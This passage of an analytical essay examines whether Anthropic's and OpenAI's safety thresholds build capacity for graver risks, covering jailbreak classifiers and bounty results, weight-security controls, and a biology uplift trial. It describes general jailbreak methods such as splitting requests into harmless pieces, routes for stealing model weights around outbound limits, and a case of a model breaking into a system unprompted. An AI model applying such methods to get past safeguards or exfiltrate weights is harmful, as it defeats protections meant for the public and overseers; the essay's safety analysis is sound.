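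According to Karnofsky, when Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4, people took the old policy to mean that the company would have to protect its weights from state-backed programs, and perhaps make its models resistant to jailbreaks by states. Leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet such standards in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. For example, the company might have had to offer its models only in very limited settings.

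The urgency that had driven ASL-3 was gone. The goals felt "daunting and abstract", and staff seemed able only to gamble on long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or to improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky concluded that public goals motivate people when they are ambitious but achievable. He said, by comparison, that he would run a faster 5K by trying to beat his personal record than by aiming for the world record.

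This is a more serious problem for the capacity argument than a shortage of suitable tools, because the argument relies on thresholds as forcing functions. According to Karnofsky, that mechanism failed at the next level.

He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds, since finding otherwise would have required a damaging pause. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but under such pressure, a company willing to assume the worst at ASL-3 may not do so at ASL-4. A company unsure whether its model had reached ASL-3 could activate the safeguards and still release it, while under the old policy the same caution at ASL-4 could have meant a pause.

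One of the graver thresholds in Anthropic's current policy covers a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic plans to respond with protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry as a whole do considerably more at this threshold, so that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. The ASL-3 work therefore carries over, but it would not be enough by Anthropic's own standard.

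A defender of the capacity argument could answer that the company has only just switched to goals it can achieve. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the experimental research projects on extreme security that it had promised in February. But launching a project is easier than completing it, and these projects came from the new list of goals, so they are weak evidence of what activating ASL-3 achieved.

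### Whether a company should stop alone

Karnofsky does not think Anthropic should have paused for a long time to meet the ASL-4 standards. He argued that some companies not far behind would treat the pause as an opportunity and would probably find it easier to raise money and hire. Anthropic would also lose influence, because a company that is winning a race can more credibly propose that everyone slow down.

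Karnofsky expected a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. A company that stopped during that period would seem to be crying wolf. He could imagine circumstances in which stopping unilaterally would be right, and had written some of them down privately, but he didn't trust anyone to define them well enough in advance for a binding promise.

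Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has not yet matched its competitors' safeguards and has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has contained the risk. If there are several close competitors with uneven safeguards, which is likelier, it has promised only to consider a pause.

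Critics think this reasoning makes the problem worse. Mowshowitz expected competitors' behavior to become a nearly universal excuse for going ahead, and thought that a leading company that endorses the logic of a race makes others less willing to make sacrifices. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter he quotes, argued that companies help create the political will they say is missing. McInnis wrote that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up valuable protections, the company should have been saying so as loudly as possible and calling for a coordinated pause.

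Williams and Freund noted that an actual pause would have been a credible warning, while a report admitting unacceptable risk would not get the same reaction. They still preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. But they argued that if the problem really is collective action, the company should push harder for regulation.

By November, Anthropic was doing more of that. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes laws Amodei proposed that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. The jump in Anthropic's share price is also weak evidence against Karnofsky's fear that a company acting alone would mainly help its competitors. It is weak because he was discussing a pause in development, and a company that withholds a model from the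 public can keep training the next one.

Habryka partly agreed with Karnofsky here. He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling up its models and campaign for a general pause, but he thought that stopping because of the old policy would look like self-sabotage. Much of the remaining disagreement comes down to four questions about what early activations can prepare a company to do:

- Can defenses that stop novices from making known weapons also stop well-funded experts, or attackers in other fields?
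- Can a security program designed to keep out criminals grow into one that keeps out states, or would a company have to rebuild much of how it works?
- Is evidence that is good enough to justify adding safeguards also good enough to justify stopping, when stopping costs so much more?
- Does anyone, inside these companies or outside them, have the power to withhold a finished model or withdraw one that customers already use?

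## Whether misuse defenses carry over from one threshold to the next

Anthropic built its ASL-3 defense to stop a novice who wants to make a biological weapon and needs a lot of help. The specialists it consulted expected such a novice to question a model repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, because an attacker without one would keep running into refusals. It did not try to keep every dangerous fact from getting out.

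In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper that introduced the classifiers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a simple model to explain why this should work. They treat a weapons project as a chain of separate steps and assume, based on their most successful tester, that an attacker would get a detailed answer 60% of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting detailed answers to twenty questions in a row is about 1 in 27,000. But this holds only if the attempts are independent, and a universal jailbreak can unlock all twenty answers at once.

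### How the ASL-3 defense works

The defense starts with a written list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The rules sort uses of the model into those that are forbidden, those that may be legitimate but are relevant to weapons, and those that are clearly harmless. A model that almost never refuses then writes example questions and answers for each group. Other programs translate the examples, reword them and disguise them as an attacker might.

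Anthropic uses these examples to train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. The second can stop Claude partway through an answer. Without the harmless examples, the classifiers block too much.

The slower monitoring systems catch more because they have more computing time, but they can't stop an answer that a user has already received. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often attackers get through and how often the faster classifiers block something harmless.

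Outside testers who found a universal jailbreak could earn between $1,500 and $26,000, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). A skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find one that earned the top reward would make $520 an hour. Anthropic hired other firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, partly to see whether criminals were paying more.

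When someone reports a jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, and Anthropic retrains the classifiers on those. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

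Finally, when customers apply for exemptions, Anthropic's staff check by hand that they are legitimate, keep their systems secure and have followed the rules in the past. The company then lifts particular blocks for those who pass and continues to monitor how they use the model.

Even with all these defenses, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. Someone who needed help for months would find that their jailbreak kept failing.

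### What the tests found

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, to extract answers from it to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even across all of their own attempts.

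However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers on a new list of rules about chemical weapons. In automated tests, these cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. They added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computation. These classifiers were practical to use, but it was the prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack.

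A later public challenge showed that determined people could get past classifiers trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first question, four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to beat because they were smaller and had to refuse fewer requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the successor system. The researchers first attacked the old system and found two general weaknesses. An attacker could break a request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The researchers then replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads both sides of a conversation together. This worked better but took 50% more compute to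 run.

They more than offset that added computation by putting a probe in front of the classifier. A probe is a check that takes very little computation because it reads internal activity the guarded model already produces as it writes. This probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds roughly 1% to computation.

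| | First generation (2025) | Successor (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human testing | About 4,700 hours, on a prototype that refused 44% of traffic | About 1,700 hours, on the production-grade system |
| Universal jailbreaks found in that testing | None | None |
| Other measure of attack success | Under 5% of automated attacks, down from 86% | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
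| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Added computation | 23.7% | About 1% |

The savings are large and well measured, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because serious vulnerabilities (attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions) are rare. Testers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At the same rate, 198,000 attempts against the new system would yield three or four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

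Even so, this is what the capacity argument predicts. The team kept the method, applied what it had learned from earlier attacks and greatly reduced the defense's overhead within a year. Lower overhead may matter as much as strength, because a company is more likely to keep a safeguard that adds 1% overhead than one that adds 24%.

### From biology to cybersecurity at OpenAI

OpenAI's safeguards are a harder test of whether defenses carry over because the company extended them to a different field. Its 2025 system for biology had two tiers. The first, which OpenAI called "a fast, topical classifier model" in a description quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, decided only whether a conversation was about biology. OpenAI used the same phrase in September 2026 for the first tier of Astra's safeguards, which also looks for conversations about cybersecurity. A slower model then compares anything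 flagged with a detailed list of threats and blocks the high-risk answers.

OpenAI had been building up its cyber safeguards since February 2026, so Astra's defense against misuse was a mixture of old and new parts.

| Part of the defense | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Two-tier check of conversations | Biology safeguards of 2025, extended to cybersecurity |
| Classifiers that read the model's internal activity | GPT-5.6, but OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model |
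| Tests against known jailbreaks | Attacks collected in earlier rounds of testing |
| Training that helps the model itself resist jailbreaks | New techniques for Astra |
| Stricter refusals for accounts that look risky | New for Astra |
| Monitoring that takes in more of a high-risk user's activity | Expanded for Astra |

The best-known result is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test with cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading model of the previous generation. OpenAI ran this test with its production classifiers switched off, so the figures measure the model's own resistance, not how often an attacker would beat the whole system. The prompts also came from attacking models that OpenAI had instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognize familiar attacks, OpenAI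 took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

In biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk prompts and 10.3% of the severe ones, while Astra refused 97.3% and 98.2%. OpenAI had been applying High safeguards in biology since mid-2025, yet the model itself still failed to refuse most of these attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, did about as badly. The selection of prompts exaggerates the weakness, but the earlier activations seem to have improved the filters around the model far more than the model itself.

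After OpenAI improved its training techniques, refusals rose sharply in biology, cybersecurity and violence together. Two cheaper models released later in September also improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. A general technique like this carries over easily between fields. But OpenAI may not have needed to reach a danger threshold to develop it, since companies have many reasons to want models that are hard to manipulate.

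Tests of the model and its safeguards together were mostly encouraging. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, and four outside firms found no jailbreak that met the company's severity criteria. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added further mitigations in response.

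The nonprofit SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, using biology requests. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with Sol's 99%.

### Stronger attackers and blurrier boundaries

Anthropic could keep false refusals low in 2025 partly because its classifiers covered only biological weapons. It acknowledged weaker protection against those routes to a weapon that it had not focused on. This narrow approach became much harder with Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model released in mid-2026.

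Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a different kind of attacker from the novice considered at ASL-3. Sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and the company pointed to US intelligence findings that several states probably have biological or chemical weapons programs. Anthropic could not yet separate harmful requests from legitimate ones precisely enough, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent them to a less capable model.

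Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. This reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. Experience with ASL-3 helped because Anthropic already had a method for changing what the classifier blocks and could release the model for other uses in the meantime.

But Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company could defend against novices by blocking a small set of topics and letting nearly everyone else through, but defending against experts has required it to block most of the professional field and start deciding which users to trust. Vetting customers, a minor part of the ASL-3 defense, then becomes the main way for scientists to use the model.

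OpenAI is at an earlier stage with this problem. Its High safeguards in biology use refusals, blocks and bans to wear down novices, who it assumes need repeated, tailored help. In September 2026, OpenAI was still developing threat scenarios for the Critical level, which concerns experts, and drawing up a list of possible safeguards.

In cybersecurity, the boundary is blurry even for routine work. Someone hired to test a company's defenses uses many of the same techniques as a criminal. What separates them is permission, and a classifier usually can't tell from the text whether a user has it. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

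- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which it blocks.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, which it also blocks for now, although security professionals do this work every day.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, many of which it allows.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, which it means to allow but sometimes blocks because of a safety margin that it made wider for Fable 5.

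This boundary also moves as other companies' models improve. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models can find, but not flaws that only Fable 5 could. Its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks also depends on what other tools can do. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have counted as dangerous, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects that flaw. Such rules therefore go out of date, though people who have learned to write and revise them keep a useful skill.

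Early tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards suggest that the general approach works in the new field. SC Media reported that a private bounty program with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks. But a few outside testers had some success. Trajectory Labs, for instance, got another Claude model with the same safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox after five days of work.

Much now depends on vetting. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit with standard safeguards, and 92% with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders. A defender's stolen account could be more useful to an attacker than a good jailbreak. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat planning and requires individuals with this access to use stronger account security.

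### Less time to respond

Anthropic's plan for rapid patching works well against an attacker who needs weeks or months, but much less well against a cyberattack. In one supervised laboratory test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and build a working exploit. If a jailbreak gave an outsider access to that ability, patching the jailbreak the next day could be too late. A defense that fails one day in ten is a serious obstacle to a project lasting months, but an attacker who needs only one day can wait until the defense fails.

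AI agents also change the arithmetic from Sharma and colleagues. If each step has a 60% chance of success, a twenty-step project is almost certain to fail, but a one-step project still succeeds 60% of the time. An agent can reduce a long project to something close to a single request from the user. The classifiers can still check each of the agent's actions, so they have many chances to stop it. Defense therefore depends far more on catching an attack as it happens, and less on learning from it afterward.

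An attacker can also spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts and products so that each part looks acceptable. OpenAI's wider monitoring of high-risk users is meant to catch this. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers had a simpler task, because they mostly had to recognize dangerous information in a conversation.

### When no user asked for the attack

Misuse defenses are designed for cases where a person tries to use a model to cause harm. OpenAI also had to consider that Astra might break into a system without anyone asking it to. In that case there may be no suspicious request for a classifier to detect, and banning users, vetting them or paying them to report jailbreaks would not help much either.

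Some of the same tools could still be useful, since an exploit looks much the same whoever is behind it. After the Hugging Face accident, OpenAI tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that those then protecting its public products would have prevented it. This supports the idea that misuse defenses carry over, although it rests on OpenAI's own reconstruction. The accident also exposes a practical difficulty, which is that developers often switch misuse filters off when they measure dangerous abilities. They do this because a filter that blocks hacking would also spoil a test of hacking, but it means the filters may be missing when a model has the most opportunity to do damage.

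Sharma and colleagues thought their method could be adapted to misaligned models by rewriting its rules. That is harder than adding another weapon to the list, because deleting a folder or sending a file is harmless if the user wanted it but may be serious if not. A monitor therefore has to compare what the model does with what the user authorized. For Astra, OpenAI added a separate monitoring system for such actions, based on the one it already used to watch models inside the company.

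## Whether security programs carry over to stronger attackers

Classifiers and customer vetting are useless against someone who has stolen the weights. Anthropic therefore had to build a security program alongside its ASL-3 misuse defenses, and it designed that program mainly to stop criminals. At graver thresholds, the concern is theft by states.

### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Anthropic began with six routes to the model weights. An attacker might take over an employee's laptop, tamper with a supplier's software, break into an office or coerce someone who works there, or get into the company's cloud systems. Once inside, the attacker might expand their access and then move the weights out.

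Of the more than 100 controls that the company added to block these routes, Anthropic described four in some detail:

- An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires automatically, so one hijacked account is less likely to expose the weights.
- Employees' devices run only software on an approved list, which stops the cruder kinds of malware.
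- Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature. Claude helps to check routine changes so that engineers don't lose much time.
- The limits on outbound data were, in Anthropic's view, more unusual and experimental than the other controls.

Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees in security or related roles, near the bottom of the range its policy had anticipated. When it activated the standard in May 2025, it was still removing exceptions and workarounds from its controls.

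Anthropic's standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, politically motivated hackers, and state programs that attack widely without singling the company out. It excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically, the ten or so non-state groups with similar resources and, after Anthropic loosened the standard in May 2025, insiders who worked for a state or could get access to the weights.

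Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected testing to confirm that a model at this threshold would add little to the harm they could already do. A state with its own weapons scientists has little use for help aimed at someone with an undergraduate degree. But that reasoning fails for a model that helps experts design new weapons or automates AI research, because a state could gain a great deal by stealing it.

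### What a limit on outbound data buys

Outbound limits take advantage of the size of the weights. Suppose they occupy two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief needs 16,000 seconds to copy them, which is about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes about 18.5 days. (These numbers are illustrative.)

A thousand-word answer is tiny by comparison, at roughly 6 kilobytes, so the slower connection could still carry about 200 of them every second. A service with millions of users would need more capacity, and each added connection gives a thief another route for getting data out.

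An 18.5-day transfer gives the security team more than two weeks to spot unusual traffic and cut it off, whereas a thief can finish a 4.4-hour transfer overnight. But RAND (2024) warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* that most advanced, persistent intrusions by groups such as state hackers go undiscovered for years. To stretch the theft in this example to a year, Anthropic would have to lower the limit to about half a megabit per second. A thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some quality, and get them out in under five days.

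Some attackers can avoid the limit. An employee might carry the weights out on a drive. An intruder might disable the limit, find a less protected copy, or tamper with the model without removing it. The limit also doesn't protect the know-how behind a model, which a thief could use to build a similar one. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some of that knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

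RAND found that some security experts thought these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive.

### RAND's five levels

RAND used interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what it adds |
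|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year | Output limits enforced by hardware, four independent layers |
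| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for the weights, eight independent layers |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires less than RAND's similarly named SL3 in one important respect. RAND wanted SL3 to stop disgruntled employees, including those with authorized access to the weights, but ASL-3 doesn't cover people with that access. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit drafting a standard for the top level, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might be starting on parts of SL4. This was a personal guess, since companies don't publish their levels.

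RAND thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5, which it had called impossible for now. The experts agreed far less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

A later assessment is a little more hopeful. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to give companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of switching it on within six months of deciding to. SL5 is meant to defend against the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft is a plan for making SL5 possible, and it leaves open whether a company can vet its employees well enough without government involvement. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues more firmly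 that SL5 requires "measures far beyond what private firms can provide", such as counterintelligence support.

### What carries over, and what a company would have to build anew

Several ASL-3 controls have stricter counterparts in the SL5 draft.

| What Anthropic built for ASL-3 | What the SL5 draft requires |
|---|---|
| A second person approves access to the weights | Two people authorize critical operations involving the weights, and the most secure areas have a two-person rule |
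| Employees' devices run only approved software | Machines with access to the weights run only code that the developer has tested and signed |
| A limit on the rate of outbound data | A limit enforced by hardware, on a network with no outside connection |
| Equipment from vetted vendors | Tamper-resistant AI chips, and physical inspection of critical hardware with techniques such as X-rays |

The outbound limit is the best example. Anthropic introduced it as an experiment in 2025, and less than a year later Thiergart and colleagues made a stricter version central to their design. What Anthropic learned about data flows by building the limit also carries over. People carry over too, since members of the security teams at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft.

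Much of the rest would be new. From SL4 upward, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Companies need chips that can protect the weights even from the computer the chips are plugged into, and today's commercial chips don't do this well enough. Chipmakers take years to develop such features, so an AI company has to press for them long before it needs them. It also needs buildings shielded to keep radio signals from leaking out.

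The SL5 draft would also change how a company trains models. Each set of machines with direct access to the weights would have to stay within one facility. Any transfer that exceeds the outbound limit would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. The company would have to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks, but nobody can reliably do that against sophisticated attackers.

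These are differences in kind, at least for a company that sells access to its models over the internet. RAND exempted models in commercial use from complete isolation and said more research was needed before a company could serve them to customers at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company that is close to fully automating AI research and would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. Anthropic could release a model with ASL-3 security, but SL5 is much easier to imagine for a model that customers cannot use.

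Withholding a model therefore makes stronger security more feasible but does not provide it. The weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist, so the protections have to be ready during training. A company that discovers a graver danger only after training cannot construct a shielded building in the weeks before launch.

Graver thresholds may not all require SL5. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry, both for models that help experts create new biological weapons and for models that automate research. For the latter, it also wants protection against malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Thiergart and colleagues think a company approaching automated research needs SL5. Their view seems more plausible for a model that could shift the balance of power between states, since it would surely be a top-priority target.

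Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly strengthen adversaries with fewer resources. ASL-3 is not meant to stop ten or so non-state groups, which were set apart partly by their ability to exploit unknown software flaws. Astra can now exploit such flaws within hours. If ordinary criminals get access to similar models, a program built to stop them will need some of the SL4 measures to remain effective.

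### Karnofsky's mixed verdict

Holden Karnofsky credits the ASL-3 policy with making Anthropic expand its security program faster, which he considers good. He is less sure about the focus on protecting model weights, which he had helped promote before he came to appreciate how hard it is to protect them from the strongest attackers. He thought the outbound limits were a pretty good bet, but accepted that others might reasonably disagree.

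His main worry is that these prominent projects drew effort away from what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small fixes that make a company harder to attack by any route. This is a real danger when thresholds are used to force security improvements, because a named control is easy to announce and check off against a standard even if a single neglected server still gives attackers a way in.

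RAND's advice supports him. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that solid foundations are important, and it warned that strength against one type of attack does not make up for weakness against another. It generally recommended finishing one security level before investing in the next, but said companies that must climb several levels within a few years should start early on measures with long lead times. Anthropic is probably in that position, so it has to work on the small fixes and the long-term projects at the same time.

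### Progress on Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals introduced in February 2026, includes "moonshot" projects that explore defenses against the best-resourced attackers. It also includes a goal called "Leveling up across the board," which covers many basic improvements.

Basic security work and preparation against states soon competed for staff. In May, Anthropic (2026) postponed the first phase of a project on isolated networks from May 15 to September 30 so that it could speed up the basic work. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. The delay seems to set back preparation against states, but someone who shared Karnofsky's worry would recommend it.

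By October 19, the company was more optimistic. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would reduce productivity, and that it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into its real systems. The first phase had required only an inventory and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026), so the prototypes went beyond it. But the project was also meant to simulate matching physical security, which Anthropic set aside in favor of other work. That omission matters against states because they can send people as well as use malware.

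Another moonshot project deals with intruders who alter or replace a model without stealing it, a threat that outbound limits don't address. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. During this work, it began signing all model output that passes through its internal systems. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless error.

Anthropic has not yet reached its larger goals. By January 1, 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by employees or models. This could begin to close the gap ASL-3 left in protection against sophisticated insiders. The basic improvements are due on July 1, 2027, and the company promises to complete only "a strong majority" of them. In October it added the physical security of data centers to these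 improvements because it is building more data centers of its own.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. That would be months before the deadline for the basic improvements and at least a year before the SL5 Task Force expects its standard to be achievable.

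## Evidence good enough to add safeguards and evidence good enough to stop

Claude Opus 4 fell short of one of the scores that Anthropic associated with ASL-3. In that test, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, plans written with Opus 4 scored 63% and the internet group's scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53 rather than the required 2.8. Every plan contained critical failures.

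Anthropic activated ASL-3 anyway. The 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could have been as high as 3. Opus 4 had also clearly outperformed the previous model on other tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from anything they had tried. Anthropic wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model had reached the threshold.

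If a developer cannot rule out that a model has passed a danger threshold, that is a good reason to add safeguards. But this can be the case whether the chance that the model has passed it is 2% or 60%, and it can be the case just because the tests are crude. A halt takes a product away from customers and money away from investors, and it may require a government to restrain a whole industry. The people affected will want to know whether the chance is nearer 2% or 60%.

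### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic called this predicament the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results did not show that the risk was high either, because a model can answer virology questions without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory. Anthropic could take precautions with its own models while it was unsure, but it found that uncertain evidence made a "weak external case" for asking other companies and governments to act.

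The next step was to test beginners in a laboratory. Anthropic had tried this in 2024 with eight people and some basic procedures. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. This suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. Because eight people were too few to settle the question, Anthropic co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics.

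### What the laboratory trial found

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

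Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which procedures to follow and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Three of the five tasks formed a "core" sequence that stood in for building a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The main measure was how many people completed all three. The task-by-task figures come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

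| Task | Succeeded with AI models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The top row represents four people with AI and five without it, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that the models were equally likely to double those odds or to have no effect. After learning only that the difference was not statistically significant, they should still give doubling about a 40% chance.

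Other measures looked better for the models. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from cutting beginners' success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

The trial was still worth running. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that AI would raise completion of the core tasks from 12% to 27%, and the results make an effect that large look unlikely for the average beginner using mid-2025 models. But an attacker may not be average. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and some might have done better with more practice at prompting. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory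 and combine the tasks into a single project, which participants did not have to do. Hong and colleagues warned against using their figures as a worst case.

By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in an essay published by METR (2026) that four new frontier models had appeared while the trial was running. The researchers gave participants two models released during the trial, but one arrived in the final week. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for an AI company. Time and skilled staff were harder to find, since four people had to concentrate on the trial for over a year.

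Righetti proposed running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests. This would suit ASL-3 quite well. A company that hosts its own model can strengthen safeguards later, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But Righetti said the plan fails where a company cannot reverse a release or where too much could go wrong between trials. Those conditions are much more likely at graver thresholds. The trials would also be harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at designing something new is difficult to define, and the work needs closer supervision.

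Even a dramatic result might leave room for argument. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful, and they associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A company calling for a halt on those grounds would still have to persuade people that the original likelihood was high enough for a doubling to matter. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk did move closer together after they saw the real trial's results and one another's forecasts.

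### Two bars for two decisions

A simple model shows why evidence can be ample for one decision and inadequate for the other. It is purely an illustration, with invented numbers. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the model is past the threshold;
- *L* be the loss if it is and the developer does nothing;
- *s* be the share of that loss that safeguards remove;
- *a* be the cost of the safeguards;
- *h* be the cost of halting, which for simplicity prevents the whole loss.

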